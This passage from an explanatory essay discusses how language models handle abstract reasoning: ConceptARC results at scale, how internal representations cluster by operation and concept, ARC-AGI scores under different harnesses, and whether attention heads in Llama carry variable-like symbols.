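ConceptARC, which Moskvichev and colleagues published in 2023, tests a broader kind of generality. It is based on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of puzzles that François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC groups such puzzles by 16 concepts, including "inside and outside" and "same and different", so that a solver who understands a concept should succeed in all its variations. In the original tests, people did far better than the automated solvers, including GPT-4. That result is now out of date, and ten puzzles per concept were too few to tell much about how a model represents a concept.

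Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, built a generator to make 100 new puzzles per concept, each with three solved examples and ten test grids. They reviewed all the puzzles by hand, and an independent annotator recognised the intended concept in 96.75% of them. They then tested open models that write out their reasoning, and counted an answer as correct only if every cell of the grid was right.

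The best of these models, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the test grids. It did well on "centre" (83%) and "above and below" (73%) but badly on "order" (40%), "same and different" (36%) and "count" (33%). The low score on "same and different" is surprising because even much smaller models solve the repetition problems almost perfectly. But comparing two shapes in a grid is much harder than matching two identical tokens, and a mechanism that matches tokens may not be able to compare shapes.

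Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one test grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. Mondorf and colleagues conclude that the models don't apply rules consistently. But if the model had had the same independent 63.5% chance of solving every grid, it would have solved all ten in only about 1% of the puzzles (0.635¹⁰), so it handled some rules much more reliably than others. In the puzzles it didn't fully solve, exact scoring makes it hard to tell whether it used the wrong rule or made a mistake applying the right one. A model that always found the rule but made an error on a random 10% of grids would solve all ten in only 35% of the puzzles.

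Scores also depended on the number of examples for each rule. A small vision model with 18 million parameters, which the researchers trained only on the solved examples, scored 17.6% with three examples per puzzle. With 24, it scored 77.4% and solved all ten grids in 58.3% of the puzzles. However, it learned a separate vector for each puzzle during training, so it did not infer rules on the spot as the language models had to.

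### Clusters of operations

Mondorf and colleagues also examined the internal values of the models just after they had read the three examples. They asked how often two puzzles with a common label lie closer together than two with different labels, which would be 50% by chance. In layer 39 of Qwen3.5-27B the results were:

| Common label | Closer together |
|---|---|
| Operation, such as recolouring, removing or moving | 73.4% |
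| Concept | 64.5% |
| Layout of the grid | 62.5% |
| Which objects the operation applies to | 57.7% |

The early layers mainly grouped puzzles by layout, and later ones by operation. Visual resemblance explains only part of the grouping by operation. When the researchers compared puzzles that looked alike, the figure for operations fell only to 71.6%, while measurements of the grids themselves gave about 60%.

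The model has a general representation of "move" or "recolour" that covers very different puzzles, which favours premise 1. This differs from the generality ConceptARC's designers had in mind, because puzzles about "inside and outside" don't group together as strongly. Half of the 16 concepts, such as "copy" and "move to boundary", are kinds of operation, so even the 64.5% probably overstates how well the model groups puzzles by spatial ideas.

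But weak clustering doesn't mean that a concept is missing. Qwen3.5-27B solved 73% of the "above and below" grids, so it must somehow keep track of which objects are above others. The analysis shows only which property dominates the internal values at one point in the prompt. It is also correlational, as Mondorf and colleagues acknowledge. They propose shifting a puzzle's representation towards another cluster to see whether the model carries out that cluster's operation, a test similar to the role swaps in Llama.

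### High scores on ARC-AGI

The strongest recent models can solve nearly all puzzles of the original ARC type, now called ARC-AGI-1. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reports in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) that Anthropic's model of that name scored 97.5%. The ConceptARC study used only open models, so it doesn't show how well the leading commercial models would do on the study's new puzzles.

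ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of interactive environments whose rules a player has to discover. People can solve all of them, while the best model at the time of release scored about 0.5%. In July Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation gives two scores for OpenAI's model, both from the day of its release in September:

- 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that passes information between the environment and the model, which the foundation uses to compare models from different companies
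- 99.9% with a harness that uses features designed by OpenAI for managing what the model keeps in view

The weights presumably contained the same knowledge in both tests, so more than a third of the higher score depended on the surrounding software. Neither score shows how the model found the rules. It might represent them with variables, as Llama does with ABA, or write down one guess after another in ordinary language and test each against what it has seen. It might also reach the right answer with a narrower rule than the designer intended. To check for this, Beger and colleagues (2025) asked models to state the rule behind their answers to ConceptARC puzzles, as well as measuring accuracy.

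The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months is not evidence of a threshold either, because the scores come from different commercial models whose training is undisclosed, and developers often use reinforcement learning to improve the written reasoning that such tests require.

### How general the symbols are

Premise 1 holds for the repetition problems. The role labels in Llama work for tokens that have never appeared together, and removing the attention heads that carry these labels destroys the model's ability to solve the problems. The patching experiments provide more direct evidence than most studies of arithmetic, because they change a token's role without changing the token.

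It is less clear whether the labels are variables in the full sense. In every ABA problem, A is also the first item in its row, so "the value of A" and "the first item" always refer to the same thing. Yang and colleagues tried rules with four items and found that the symbolic induction heads attend to items mainly according to their position in the row. Rows of different lengths would be a better test. If a model learned from short rows that the last item repeats the first, and then correctly completed a row of seven items, its label would have to represent more than a fixed position.

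In an earlier version of their paper, Yang and colleagues wrote that Llama probably carries out only an approximate form of the three stages, since its labels retain traces of the tokens. They linked this to content effects, in which the subject matter of a logical problem affects how well a model solves it. People show these effects too, so imperfect symbols don't rule out human-like reasoning. But a model with such symbols may follow the same rule more reliably with some material than with other material, much as GPT-J adds common numbers more accurately than rare ones.

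Researchers do not know how much of a model's reasoning these mechanisms explain. The three stages explain how a model chooses a single next token in short, regular prompts, but a model may write thousands of tokens before solving an ARC puzzle. Symbol abstraction heads could be active at many points in that text, for example whenever the model applies a rule it has just stated to a new grid. Researchers could test this by removing the heads from Qwen3.5-27B, if it has them, and checking whether its ConceptARC accuracy falls more than when they remove the same number of other heads.
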